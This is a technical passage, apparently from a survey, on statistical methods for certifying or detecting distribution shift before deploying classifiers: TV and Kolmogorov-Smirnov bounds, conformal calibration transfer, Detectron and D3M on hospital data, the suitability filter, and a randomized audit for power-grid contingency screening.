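Hore and Barber illustrate this with 200 observations from each of two normal distributions in 20 dimensions. The means differed only along the first direction, and they varied the spread in the other 19. The estimates for large and small shifts were clearly different when that spread was small, but when it was large, the estimates were at nearly the same noise level with or without a shift.

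The certificate doesn't require the deployer to know k, and a wrong guess can't cause a false acceptance. If the data have many effective dimensions, the bound is close to 1. Photographs probably lie near curved surfaces rather than flat ones, and it is an open question whether the result extends to those. Projecting the data onto a few directions first would lower the bound, but the certificate would then cover only those directions.

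### The distribution of one score

Another way to get a useful upper bound is to reduce each input to one number, such as the model's confidence, and measure the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. This distance compares the two distributions only on events of the form "the score is at most c".

The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality makes an upper bound possible without assumptions. For n independent scores, the observed cumulative distribution stays within e of the true one everywhere, except with probability at most 2 × exp(−2ne²). Allowing for both samples and a total error probability of η gives

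true distance ≤ observed distance + √(log(4/η)/(2n)) + √(log(4/η)/(2m)).

At 95% confidence and with 50 scores in each sample, the two margins add up to 0.42. Hore and Barber's argument gives a smaller margin here too, 0.24. This margin is valid because the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is also the largest difference over a set of events, and changing one observation can move it by at most 1/n or 1/m.

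The next table compares the bounds for one standard normal measurement that has not shifted. The numbers, except those for TV, are approximate averages of the 95% upper bound, calculated with Hore and Barber's simple margin.

| Distance | 50 in each sample | 200 | 1,000 | What a small value leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 1 at least 95% of the time | 1 at least 95% of the time | 1 at least 95% of the time | no shift larger than that value |
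| TV between ten equal bins | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.11 | changes within a bin |
| Blurred TV, noise 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.12 | changes finer than the noise |
| Blurred TV, noise 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | the same, but coarser |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.09 | rises and falls that offset one another |

None of these distances can certify a tolerance of 0.10 from 50 observations in each sample, because the margin alone exceeds it.

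A Kolmogorov-Smirnov certificate of 0.05 guarantees that the share of scores above any cut-off has changed by at most five percentage points, so a lender who approves everyone above a fixed score knows that the approval rate will barely change. But the rest of the distribution can change more. In the credit example, where ten bins that each held 10% of scores came to hold 5% and 15% alternately, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the binned scores is 0.05, while the TV is 0.25. The certificate also doesn't cover differences between inputs that get the same score.

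### Wider answers instead of refusal

When the distance is large, a gate can make the model's answers more cautious instead of stopping the model. Doula (2026), in *Conformal Calibration Transfer*, uses a bound on one score to decide how cautious a classifier's answers should be. The method builds on conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of answers large enough to include the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

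Setting the size of these sets normally requires labelled examples from the target. Doula considers a change of sensor, where the labels belong to images from the old sensor but the model reads images from the new one. The developer also has unlabelled pairs of images that show the same scene through both sensors. The procedure has three steps:

1. Use the pairs to train a network that translates old-sensor images into imitation new-sensor images.
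2. Translate the labelled images, keep their labels, and record for each one how little probability the model gives to the correct label.
3. Find the level that 90% of these values don't exceed, and include in each answer set every label whose value is within that level.

If the translation is imperfect, real images may be harder than the imitations and the sets will miss the right label too often. Doula therefore compares the model's uncertainty on real and translated images, looking only for real images being more uncertain. Let g be the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz upper bound on that gap and r the allowed rate of misses. The method replaces r with

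r* = max(0, r − g).

With r = 0.10 and g = 0.04, the threshold moves from the 90% level to the 94% level, which makes the sets larger. If the two cumulative distributions differ by at most 0.04, a threshold that covers 94% of translated cases still covers at least 90% of real ones.

The distributions that matter for this argument are those of the correct label's values, which nobody can observe without target labels. Doula assumes that their gap exceeds the gap in uncertainty by at most a slack s. The guarantee is then

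probability of including the right label ≥ 1 − r* − g − s.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose each target label is drawn uniformly at random from K classes, independently of the image. A set of predicted labels then contains the right one with probability equal to its size divided by K. Unlabelled images can't rule this case out, so a method that guarantees 90% coverage for every possible relation between images and labels must sometimes return sets that average at least 0.9K labels, or nine labels when there are ten classes.

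Doula tested the method on two real changes of sensor. The first used satellite radar images as the source and colour images as the target, with four types of land cover. The second used colour photographs of rooms as the source and depth images as the target, with 19 types of room. In both tests, the sets were meant to contain the right label 90% of the time. Each cell gives the share of sets that did, followed by the average set size.

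| Change of sensor | g | Translation alone | With the correction | Calibrated on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar to colour | 0.32 | 89.0%, 1.04 | 99.9%, 2.51 | 89%, 1.02 |
| Colour to depth | 0.067 | 87.5%, 2.58 | 91.8%, 3.62 | 90.2%, 2.66 |

The correction helped on the room data, where translation alone missed the coverage target by 2.5 points. On the land-cover data, translation alone did as well as calibration with real target labels, so the correction made the prediction sets more than twice as large for little benefit. Across a wider group of 328 configurations, translation alone fell more than one point short in 11. The correction restored the required coverage in all of them, with prediction sets about 1.8 times as large.

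Once g exceeds r, the method can't become any more conservative. It uses the largest value among the translated examples as its threshold, and the guarantee falls to 1 − g − s. For the land-cover task, that is at most 68%, far below the 99.9% observed. With a less well-trained translator, g rose to 0.78, yet the sets shrank to an average of 1.70 labels. They contained the right label 99% of the time, but the guarantee was at most 22%. Set size is therefore an unreliable warning, and a deployer should look at g itself.

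Doula used target labels to check the slack afterward. On two collections of artificially corrupted images, the slack was usually below 0.01 but reached 0.044 in the worst case, enough to lower a 90% guarantee to under 86%. Some of the published values of g also look too small. With 10,000 images from each distribution and Doula's confidence level, the margins alone come to 0.027, but several reported values are around 0.015, so they can't include the full margin.

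The formula gives a natural rule for refusal. If g is above r, the method can no longer guarantee the coverage the deployer asked for, and the deployer should get labels or not deploy the model. Unlike the customary limits on the population stability index, this threshold comes directly from an acceptable error rate.

It also shows that a small target sample can support only a weak guarantee. At Doula's 90% confidence level for g, the target sample needs at least 185 inputs to bring its margin below 0.10, even with unlimited translated images. With 50 inputs, the margin is 0.19. A clinic with 50 unlabelled patients that asked for 90% coverage could therefore get a guarantee of at most 81%, however well the translation worked.

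## Hospital data: detecting harmful shift from a few dozen patients

Fifty unlabelled patients may be enough to detect a shift that harms a model's performance, but they are too few to show that a hospital's patients resemble those in the model's source data. The earlier tests on image classifiers missed more than half of the simulated shifts at that sample size. Two later methods, Detectron (2023) and D3M (2025), test only for differences that could change the model's predictions.

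### Disagreement as a warning sign

Suppose nearly everyone with high cholesterol in the source data is over 60, and heart disease is common in this group. A classifier that relies on cholesterol and one that relies on age will both do well and mostly agree. If the target includes many young patients with high cholesterol, the two classifiers will disagree about them, and we can't tell from the source data which is right. If the target merely has more patients over 60 with high cholesterol, the population has shifted but the classifiers still agree, so the shift gives no new reason to doubt their predictions.

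Ginsberg and colleagues, who developed Detectron, call a covariate shift harmful if some set of classifiers, all accurate on the source, is more likely to disagree about a target input than about a source input. The classifiers can disagree where the source data leave the right prediction undecided. The deployed model may still happen to be right about the young patients, so a shift can be harmful in this sense without reducing accuracy.

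### How Detectron works

Detectron trains new classifiers to contradict the deployed model on the target sample while staying accurate on the source. The procedure for a batch of N unlabelled target patients is as follows:

1. Record the deployed model's answer for each patient in the batch.
2. Train a new classifier to give the correct labels on the source training data and to differ from the deployed model on the batch.
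3. Remove the patients on whom the new classifier disagrees, and train another one on those who remain. Stop after five classifiers.
4. Calculate the disagreement rate, which is the share of the N patients on whom at least one new classifier disagreed.
5. Repeat all of this on 100 random batches of N held-out source patients.
6. Raise an alarm if the target's disagreement rate is above the 95th percentile of the 100 source rates.

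Step 2 gives each target patient a weight of 1/(N + 1) and each source patient a weight of 1. Disagreeing on all 50 patients in a batch therefore counts for 50/51, slightly less than getting one more source patient right. Training also stops if accuracy on separate source data falls by more than five percentage points.

With two classes, disagreeing simply means giving the other answer. With C classes, the new classifier minimises

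−(1/(C − 1)) × sum over classes c other than the model's answer of log(probability of c),

which pushes it to spread its probability evenly over the other classes. Ginsberg and colleagues chose this because the obvious alternative, maximising the ordinary training loss, has no limit and makes training unstable.

A second version of the test uses entropy, a measure of how widely probabilities are spread. For each patient, it averages the probabilities from the deployed model and the new classifiers, then calculates the entropy of the average. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares these values between target and source, and the 100 source batches again set the threshold.

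### Why the source batches have the same size

A flexible network can learn to contradict the deployed model on almost any small batch by memorising it. In an experiment with batches of 50 photographs, the new classifiers disagreed with the deployed model on roughly a quarter to a half of the images even when nothing had shifted. A disagreement rate of 40% therefore means little without the rate that the same procedure gives on 50 source images. As with SafeML's distances, a fair comparison needs source batches of the same size. An additional reason here is that batch size affects how easily a network can memorise the batch.

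The ranking argument behind thresholds from held-out points then applies to whole batches instead of single inputs, so the chance of a false alarm is about 5%. Detectron can train on the same patients it counts disagreements on, because it treats the source batches the same way. Ginsberg and colleagues prove a result for a version that trains on part of the batch and counts disagreements on the rest, but splitting a few dozen patients would leave too few for each step.

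The argument holds only if there are enough held-out source patients to draw separate batches. The heart disease experiment had only about 120, so two random batches of 50 shared 21 patients on average. This overlap would make the 100 source rates vary less than rates from 100 new groups of patients, so the true false-alarm rate could be above 5%.

### Power with 10 to 50 cases

Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three real shifts, all of which harmed the model:

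- For heart disease, the source was patients from Cleveland and Hungary and the target was patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, with nine features each. The probability that the model ranked a random sick patient above a random healthy one fell from 0.88 to 0.70.
- For tumour detection in tissue images, the source was three hospitals and the target was another hospital with different equipment. Accuracy fell from 93% to 81%.
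- For photographs, the source was CIFAR-10 and the target was a newer set of images collected to resemble it. Accuracy fell from 87% to 77%.

The table shows the share of target batches that each test detected with 10, 20 and 50 cases, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Test | Heart patients | Tissue images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, entropy | 45%, 88%, 100% | 97%, 100%, 100% | 35%, 56%, 92% |
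| Detectron, disagreement rate | 24%, 57%, 82% | 97%, 100%, 96% | 37%, 54%, 83% |
| Entropy of an ordinary ensemble | 13%, 32%, 64% | 14%, 26%, 82% | 33%, 52%, 68% |
| Domain classifier | 15%, 51%, 98% | 11%, 59%, 59% | 3%, 4%, 4% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 9%, 12%, 27% | 42%, 62%, 69% | 24%, 10%, 5% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on class probabilities | 13%, 22%, 46% | 16%, 38%, 87% | 7%, 5%, 12% |

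Detectron's advantage is largest with the smallest samples. With ten tissue images, it detected the shift almost every time, while the best alternative detected it less than half the time. The ordinary ensemble, a set of networks trained separately and not trained to disagree, performed nearly as well as Detectron on photographs but not on the medical data. The domain classifier matched Detectron on the heart patient data once the sample reached about 40 cases.

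Each rate comes from 100 batches, so its standard error is up to five percentage points. The results on heart patients are also not strictly comparable, because Detectron and the domain classifier used decision trees while the other tests used a small neural network.

All three shifts were harmful, so the table can't show how often Detectron ignores a harmless one. Ginsberg and colleagues did show that harmless shifts exist. A network trained on digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees was about equally accurate at every angle they tested from −5 to 85 degrees. But they did not report Detectron's alarm rate on the intermediate angles.

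### D3M: monitoring without the training data

Detectron needs the labelled source data at the time of each test, and it trains new classifiers for every target batch. A manufacturer may be unable to send patient records to every hospital that uses its model. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, proposed D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), which requires neither source data nor further training once the model is in use:

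1. Train a network whose last layer gives each class a normal distribution of scores instead of a single score. The model's answer is the class with the highest average probability.
2. Draw a batch of held-out source patients. For each patient, draw random scores, convert them to probabilities and draw an answer. Do this 5,000 times to get 5,000 alternative sets of answers.
3. Calculate the share of answers in each set that differ from the model's own, and keep the largest share.
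4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 1,000 source batches and store the results.
5. Do the same for a target batch of equal size, and raise an alarm if its largest share reaches the 90th percentile of the stored values.

D3M's random answers are a much weaker substitute for Detectron's new classifiers. With the settings for the patient data, the chance that a random answer differs from the model's answer is one minus the probability the model gives to its answer. The draws for different patients are independent, so the largest share of differing answers in any set depends on the batch only through the model's confidence about each patient. If the model is 90% confident about each of 200 patients, a typical set of random answers differs from the model's on 10% of them, and the largest share among 5,000 sets is a little under 20%. D3M therefore in effect tests for falling confidence, and it will miss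 a shift that leaves the model confident but wrong.

D3M was tested on the same three shifts. It detected the shift in heart patients in 38%, 25% and 69% of batches of 10, 20 and 50. At the same batch sizes, the rates were 89%, 93% and 99% for tissue images and 40%, 45% and 74% for photographs. With batches of 200, the rate was at least 99% for every dataset. Results varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50 heart patients, so a monitor trained at one hospital could work well while one trained at another hardly worked at all.

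These rates look close to Detectron's, but the comparison favours D3M. Nguyen and colleagues allowed D3M a false-alarm rate of 10%, while the Detectron figures in their table are for a rate of 5% and for its weaker version, the disagreement rate. They also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the shifts they then tested it on, which a hospital can't do for a shift that hasn't happened yet. Finally, they reported only training runs in which the false-alarm rate on other source data was below 10%, which is reasonable in practice because a developer can check that rate before deployment.

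### Internal medicine records

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on the records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The model used about 900 features, including laboratory results from the first 48 hours, to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. Each batch had 200 patients.

The experiment on shift over time used a model trained on patients from before mid-2017 and tested on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The death rate ranged from 2.95% to 4.50%, but the model's performance barely changed. D3M raised few alarms, fewer than tests for any difference in the inputs. This is the best evidence that a monitor of this type can ignore harmless change in a hospital.

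For a harmful shift, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually replaced the test patients with people over 85. The death rate was 0.82% in the younger group and 7.82% in the older one. The model's performance fell clearly, and D3M detected the change about as well as the other methods. This is an easy test, because a rule that checked ages could detect the change from one patient over 85.

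Outcomes for this task are known after two weeks, so a hospital could also check the predictions against them. But at a death rate of 4%, a batch of 200 patients includes only about eight deaths, too few to measure accurately how well the model identifies patients at risk.

### What the D3M guarantees cover

The proofs cover an idealised version of D3M for two classes. For each batch, this version searches a chosen family of classifiers for the one that disagrees most with the deployed model, among those whose source error is no higher than the model's. The practical version replaces this search with randomly sampled predictions, so the guarantees don't apply to it.

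If no accurate classifier disagrees with the model more on the target than on the source, the idealised version's false-alarm rate is at most

α + (1 − α) × c × exp(d − n × e²),

where α is the chosen level, n is the number of labelled source examples and c is a constant. The margin e can't exceed the model's source error rate. The VC dimension d measures the flexibility of the family, as the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. The limit holds for target batches of any size.

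This limit is useful only if n × e² is larger than d. For the internal medicine records, n was about 72,000 and the error rate should be at most about 4%, because predicting survival for everyone would be wrong that often, so n × e² is at most about 116. Even a simple linear rule with 900 features has a VC dimension of 901, and the network in the experiment was far more flexible. The formula therefore gives a limit far above 100%, so the evidence for D3M's low alarm rate on these records is experimental.

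For detection, let ξ be the largest increase in disagreement, from source to target, for any one accurate classifier. If α and the allowed miss rate β are equal, the theorem requires a number of target patients of the order of

4 × (d′ + ln(1/β)) / (ξ − 2ε)²,

where ε is the model's source error rate and d′ is the VC dimension of the accurate classifiers alone. Suppose d′ is 10, β is 0.05 and ξ is 0.30. Leaving out the unspecified constant, the formula gives about 1,300 patients for an error rate of 5% and 5,200 for an error rate of 10%. At 15% or more it gives no finite number. The successes with 10 to 50 cases are therefore also experimental findings.

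Another of the paper's results is meant to show when a rise in disagreement implies a loss of accuracy, but its conditions contradict each other. It assumes that the total variation distance (TV) between source and target is at most κ, and requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε). The probability of any event, including disagreement between two fixed classifiers, can change by at most the TV, so no shift can meet both conditions. The result therefore never applies, and an alarm is not proof of lost accuracy.

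The opposite direction holds if the correct labelling rule is in the family and has not changed. The rule is then one of the accurate classifiers, so any rise in the model's error rate is a rise in its disagreement with one of them.

### Harmful shifts that cause no alarm

Even then, the idealised D3M can miss the loss of accuracy, because it compares only the largest disagreement among source patients with the largest at the new hospital. Suppose the model is wrong about 10% of source patients and another classifier is wrong about a different 10%, so that they disagree on 20%. At the new hospital, the model's error rate rises to 18%, but the other classifier now makes many of the same mistakes, and no accurate classifier disagrees with the model on more than 18% of patients. The largest disagreement has fallen from 20% to 18%, although the error rate has nearly doubled. Nguyen and colleagues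 prove that in such cases the detection rate is at most on the order of the false-alarm rate, however many patients there are. They recommend starting with a more accurate model, since two classifiers with error rates of at most ε can disagree on at most 2ε of source patients.

A family of classifiers that is too simple can miss a harmful shift. Suppose a linear model has learned from outpatients that risk rises with blood pressure. A new hospital also admits patients in shock, whose blood pressure is dangerously low. Every linear classifier that fits the outpatients may wrongly rate these patients as low risk, so the classifiers don't disagree. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with a curved boundary between two classes, where straight-line classifiers can't produce the disagreement that would reveal the shift. Classifiers from a family that is too flexible can disagree about inputs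 only slightly outside the source data, which causes false refusals.

Neither method can detect concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, and nor can the monitor for TabPFN, which also works by contradicting the deployed model. For example, a new treatment that halved the death rate among patients with the same records would not trigger an alarm.

Like tests on inputs, tests based on disagreement can miss a shift that affects only a small group of patients. Two patients in a batch of 50 can raise the disagreement rate by at most four percentage points, which is well within the chance variation between batches.

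### High power is not a similarity certificate

A test that detects many harmful shifts from a few patients is valuable for refusing deployment, but the absence of an alarm can be weak evidence that no harmful shift has occurred. With ten photographs, Detectron's entropy version detected the ten-point loss of accuracy 35% of the time. If a developer initially put the probability of this shift at 50%, the absence of an alarm would lower it only to 41%. With 50 photographs, it would fall to 8%.

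A different shift could cause as much harm with less disagreement, and neither method gives an upper limit on the loss of accuracy when there is no alarm. Under the three-outcome rule, no alarm means "undecided", even if the test has performed very well in experiments.

Disagreement provides no useful limit of this kind when the family of classifiers is sufficiently flexible. If the correct labelling rule is among the accurate classifiers, the model's error rate on a batch can't exceed the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the model there. But in a sufficiently flexible family, that rate is always 100%. The family includes a classifier that copies the deployed model everywhere except on those 50 patients, where it always contradicts the model, and its source error rate is almost exactly the same as the model's. TV has no useful upper bound for much the same reason.

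Ginsberg and colleagues found that with longer training, disagreement approached 100% on both source and target batches. Detectron avoids this by stopping its training early. The disagreement rate at that point is useful for comparing batches, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the model's error rate.

### Monitoring in practice

Most clinical monitoring is far less developed than either method. Dolin and colleagues describe it as manual, sporadic and reactive, with clinicians checking average performance. By contrast, they say, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidelines on software as a medical device emphasise prospective, statistically valid monitoring of performance in real use.

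Their figure that only 9% of registered AI tools had a surveillance plan comes from a review of 692 devices, which counted those whose approval records included a prospective study for post-market surveillance. Some manufacturers may monitor their products without mentioning it there, so the figure measures documented plans better than actual practice. Evidence from before deployment is also limited. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, and only three to studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

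A hospital can't use the FDA's database of adverse events to find out whether its own patients differ from the source population. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the database for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. It found many missing or inaccurate entries, and no information on whether the training data were representative of patients.

The FDA is still working out its approach. In August 2026 it issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on topics including monitoring after marketing (FDA, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In December, *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reported a contract for a system to track AI devices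 in use. The FDA has now authorised more than 1,600 AI devices.

Dolin and colleagues want monitoring to include a test of performance on labelled patients, with the null hypothesis that performance has fallen by no more than a tolerated amount. Only an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that performance has fallen by more than that amount, could demonstrate sustained performance, although they consider their own test particularly useful for this purpose.

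They also propose comparing the joint distribution of patient characteristics and whether the predictions were correct. This could reveal that errors have become concentrated in one group while average accuracy stays the same, a change that a batch-level disagreement rate can easily miss. The comparison also needs labels, so they suggest labeling the patients whose labels would be most informative.

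A hospital that buys a finished product usually can't run Detectron, because it lacks the labelled source data and the means to retrain the model. D3M needs only the model and the stored source values, but the manufacturer has to build it in from the start. With either method, someone has to decide how to respond to an alarm. Nguyen and colleagues suggest logging alarms for review by the hospital's model governance committee, which could order an audit or retraining.

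Refusing deployment can also harm patients. Ginsberg and colleagues give the example of a model that passes Detectron's test for two hospitals but fails it for a third, whose patients may then receive worse care. Similarly, when they trained a model only on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, Detectron quickly raised an alarm on photographs of celebrities with darker skin. The alarm was justified, but refusing to use the model would leave people with darker skin without it, so they argue that developers should collect more diverse data from the start.

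## Testing the error rate instead of the distance: the suitability filter and a power-grid audit

If Detectron or D3M raises no alarm, a clinic still has no upper limit on how much accuracy its model may have lost. Two other methods permit use only when the data support such a limit. The suitability filter predicts a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled inputs, while an audit for power grids measures the error rate on a random sample of fresh cases with known answers.

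### Predicting which answers are correct

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, consider a supplier who has a trained classifier and a customer who has only unlabelled inputs. The supplier keeps two labelled sets of source data out of training and uses the first to fit a logistic regression that predicts whether the classifier's answer to an input is correct. The regression then estimates the probability of a correct answer for every input in the second set and every input from the customer. Each group's average probability is its estimated accuracy.

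The regression uses twelve signals from the classifier's output. Some are calculated from its probabilities, such as the highest probability, the entropy and the ratio of the top two probabilities. Others are calculated from the logits, the raw scores that the classifier converts into probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the logits can contain information that the probabilities lack. One of the logit signals is the energy, which is the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits.

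The filter's performance depends heavily on which signals it uses. On satellite images from later years than the training data, energy alone worked about as well as all twelve signals together. The filter approved 81% of the cases it should have rejected when it used only the standard deviation of the logits.

### Reversing the burden of proof

The filter uses a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. It is the one-sided form of equivalence testing. The null hypothesis is that estimated accuracy has fallen by more than a margin m, and the test statistic is

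(customer average − test average + m) / √(s_c²/n_c + s_t²/n_t),

where s_c and s_t are the standard deviations of the estimated probabilities and n_c and n_t are the numbers of inputs. The filter returns "suitable" if this number is large enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The second result covers both a bad model and too little data.

The table compares this rule with an ordinary test that permits use unless it finds a significant fall. The margin is five percentage points. The calculation assumes a very large test set and normally distributed averages, with a known standard deviation of 0.25 for the estimated probabilities.

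| Customer inputs | Filter permits, no loss | Filter permits, 10-point loss | Ordinary test permits, 10-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 1% | 65% |
| 50 | 41% | 0.1% | 12% |
| 200 | 88% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With ten inputs, the ordinary test approves most of the harmful deployments. The filter blocks nearly all of them, but it also blocks most of the harmless ones. A customer who wants a harmless deployment approved therefore has a reason to collect more data under the filter, whereas the ordinary test is more likely to approve a harmful deployment when the customer supplies less data.

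The protection is weaker if the estimated probabilities are far from normally distributed. Suppose nearly every source input gets 0.95, but a tenth of the customer's inputs get 0.05. The estimated accuracy has then fallen by nine points. A sample of ten customer inputs has a 35% chance of containing none of the low values, in which case all ten values are high and nearly identical, and the filter approves. With 50 inputs, the chance of a wrong approval falls to about 3%. A test that assumed only that the values lie between 0 and 1 would not approve ten inputs in this example, because its margin would be about 0.39.

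### When the predicted accuracy is too high

The test controls errors about estimated accuracy. Its results apply to true accuracy only if the regression is calibrated on both the source data and the customer's inputs, which here means that the average estimated probability equals the share of correct answers in each. The supplier can check this on the source data but not on the customer's inputs, which are unlabelled. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) warns that uncertainty estimates well calibrated on the training distribution may collapse under shift, and that deployment rarely provides the labels to check them.

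If the calibration errors are known, Pouget and colleagues correct for them by changing the margin:

new margin = m + overestimate on the source − overestimate on the target.

Suppose accuracy really falls from 80% to 70%, but the regression estimates 80% and 76%. The apparent loss of four points is within a five-point margin, so with enough data the filter would approve. The corrected margin is 5 + 0 − 6 = −1, which means that estimated accuracy would have to rise by at least a point. (The formal definition of calibration error in the paper has the opposite sign. Anyone who put it into the formula would loosen the test in this example instead of tightening it.)

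Pouget and colleagues suggest measuring the overestimate on the target by occasionally labelling a small set of customer inputs. But the corrected test treats this measurement as exact. With 50 labelled inputs, its standard error could easily be six percentage points, more than the whole margin in the example. Pouget and colleagues did not apply the correction in their main experiments because a representative labelled sample from the customer may not be available.

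### Satellite images, cells and comments

The experiments covered satellite images in 62 categories of buildings and land use, microscope images of cells after 1,139 genetic treatments, and online comments that might be toxic. Pouget and colleagues split each dataset into groups that stood in for customers, such as images from one region or comments that mention one religion. They set the margin at zero, so a correct approval meant the classifier was at least as accurate on the customer's data as on the test data.

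| Data | Correct decisions | Approved despite lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, same years as the training data | 81.8% | 2.7% |
| Satellite images, later years | 91.9% | 1.8% |
| Cell images, same experiments | 100% | 0% |
| Cell images, new experiments | 97.5% | 3.1% |
| Comments | 93.3% | 0.2% |

On the satellite images, about 8,400 of the nearly 29,000 comparisons involved a group whose accuracy was more than three points below the test accuracy, and the filter approved none of them. However, the comparisons are far from independent, because they all combine the same 46 groups and three training runs with different splits of the source data.

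A zero margin also makes calibration errors less harmful. The regression often overestimated accuracy on the shifted images, and the overestimate grew as accuracy fell, but more slowly. A loss of 15 points might therefore look like a loss of eight, which still exceeds a zero margin. With a margin of five points, a real loss of eight could look like an acceptable loss of four. In a separate experiment with that margin, miscalibration raised the rate of wrong approvals.

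Every group had at least 666 inputs, so the experiments don't test the filter on samples of ten or fifty, where reversing the burden of proof matters most. The filter is also designed only for covariate shift, so it can approve with high confidence a model that concept shift has made useless.

### Screening power-line failures

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) uses labels from the target instead. Grid operators follow the N-1 rule, under which the network must survive the loss of any single component. To check a line, they simulate its failure and calculate whether the rerouted current would overload another line. Repeating the full calculation for every line after each possible control action takes too long, so operators score the danger of each failure with a fast linear approximation and skip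 the full calculation for those with low scores.

The scores can become misleading when a new controller runs the grid differently. Manoharan tested this on three public grid models, with 118, 300 and 1,354 connection points. The threshold was the highest score at which no more than 15% of the skipped failures in past data would have caused an overload. As the load grew, the share of skipped failures that would have caused an overload reached 50% to 86% on the smallest and largest grids but stayed within the 15% limit on the 300-point grid.

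That grid failed another test, in which Manoharan replaced its controller with one that minimised generation cost and ignored the N-1 rule. The share of all line failures that would cause an overload rose from 30% to 61%. Among the failures skipped under the old threshold, the share was 16.6%, slightly over the budget.

Adjusting the threshold as results came in didn't solve the problem. On the largest grid under stress, 97% of a set of dangerous failures had scores that predicted no overload, so no threshold could separate them from the safe failures. The adjusted threshold never brought the overload rate below about 50%.

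### A random audit of the current grid

Manoharan's solution keeps the fast score but no longer relies on it for safety. For each new operating point of the grid, the procedure is as follows:

1. Score every possible line failure with the fast approximation.
2. Choose some failures at random, regardless of score, and run the full calculation on them.
3. Starting from a strict threshold, take the audited failures that score below it and compute a 90% upper confidence bound on their overload rate. If the bound is at most 15%, try a looser threshold.
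4. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and keep the last one that passed.
5. Run the full calculation on every failure above that threshold, and skip the rest.

Because the procedure stops at the first failed test, testing several thresholds doesn't increase the risk of choosing an unsafe one. It can choose an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 10%. As written, though, the sequence starts at the lowest score, where the skipped set may contain a single line failure. One audited case isn't enough to pass the test, so the procedure would stop immediately and check everything. It needs to start with a skipped set large enough to include enough audited cases to pass. Choosing that starting point from the scores before drawing the audit preserves the guarantee.

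The audited cases come from the same population that the decision concerns, so the guarantee holds however much the grid has changed, even if the fast score is worthless. If it is worthless, no threshold passes and the operator has to run every calculation. A misleading score therefore adds computing time here, while in the suitability filter it can cause a false acceptance.

The bound applies to the whole set below the threshold, including the audited failures. If a fifth of that set was audited and all the overloads were in the rest, the overload rate among unchecked failures could be as high as 15% / 0.8 = 18.75%. In tests with groups of about 1,000 failures, the overload rate among unchecked failures exceeded 15% in 5.8% of groups on the smallest grid and in none on the other two.

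### The cost of the audit

If the audit finds no overloads, certifying an overload rate of at most 15% with 90% confidence requires 15 audited failures below the threshold. A limit of 10% requires 22, and 5% requires 45. In the experiments, the procedure also looked at the results before choosing which of eight audit sizes needed the least computation. Allowing for that choice raised the minimum for the 15% limit from 15 to 27. The table gives the share of full calculations still necessary at one operating point.

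| Grid | Line failures to consider | 15% budget | 5% budget | 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 points | 173 | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| 300 points | about 268 | 25% | 37% | 100% |
| 1,354 points | about 1,749 | 47% | 53% | 76% |

Manoharan reports savings of 29% to 75% at the 15% budget, though another table in the paper gives 23% instead of 47% for the largest grid. With the cost-minimising controller, the procedure had to check 84% of failures, so it saved only 16%, but the overload rate among the unchecked failures was 4.3%.

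A 15% budget is very loose for a rule that is supposed to allow no overloads. The actual rates at single operating points were about 1% or less, but the method doesn't guarantee rates that low. Manoharan presents it as a way to sort cases within a chosen risk budget, not as a replacement for full checks where policy requires them. Operators could also choose never to skip the checks for the most consequential failures.

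### Why labels avoid the problem of dimension

Labels turn the comparison of two complicated distributions into an estimate of one proportion. Let e be the probability that a fixed model is wrong on a target case. Each independent labelled case is either right or wrong, whether the input is one number or a million pixels. If ê is the observed error rate among n cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives

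probability that e > ê + ε ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(20) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.05 this is 599.1, so 600 labelled cases are enough to say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most five percentage points above the observed one. The required number of cases does not depend on the number of input features.

An error rate is the probability of a single event, which the developer fixes by choosing the model, whereas a certificate for total variation distance (TV) has to cover every possible event. Replacing the target distribution with a million labelled cases drawn from it would typically change the error rate by less than 0.05 percentage points, even though the TV between the two could be 1.

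A certificate for blurred TV also needs about 600 target observations for a margin of 0.05, but it doesn't cover changes in the labels. An error rate measured on labelled cases rises with harmful concept shift but not with harmless changes in the inputs.

Exact binomial bounds are often tighter than Hoeffding's. With 30 errors in 600 cases, an observed rate of 5%, Hoeffding's upper bound is 10% and the exact bound is about 6.7%. With three errors in 50 cases, the exact bound is 14.8%, which still limits the error rate but may be too high for a hospital.

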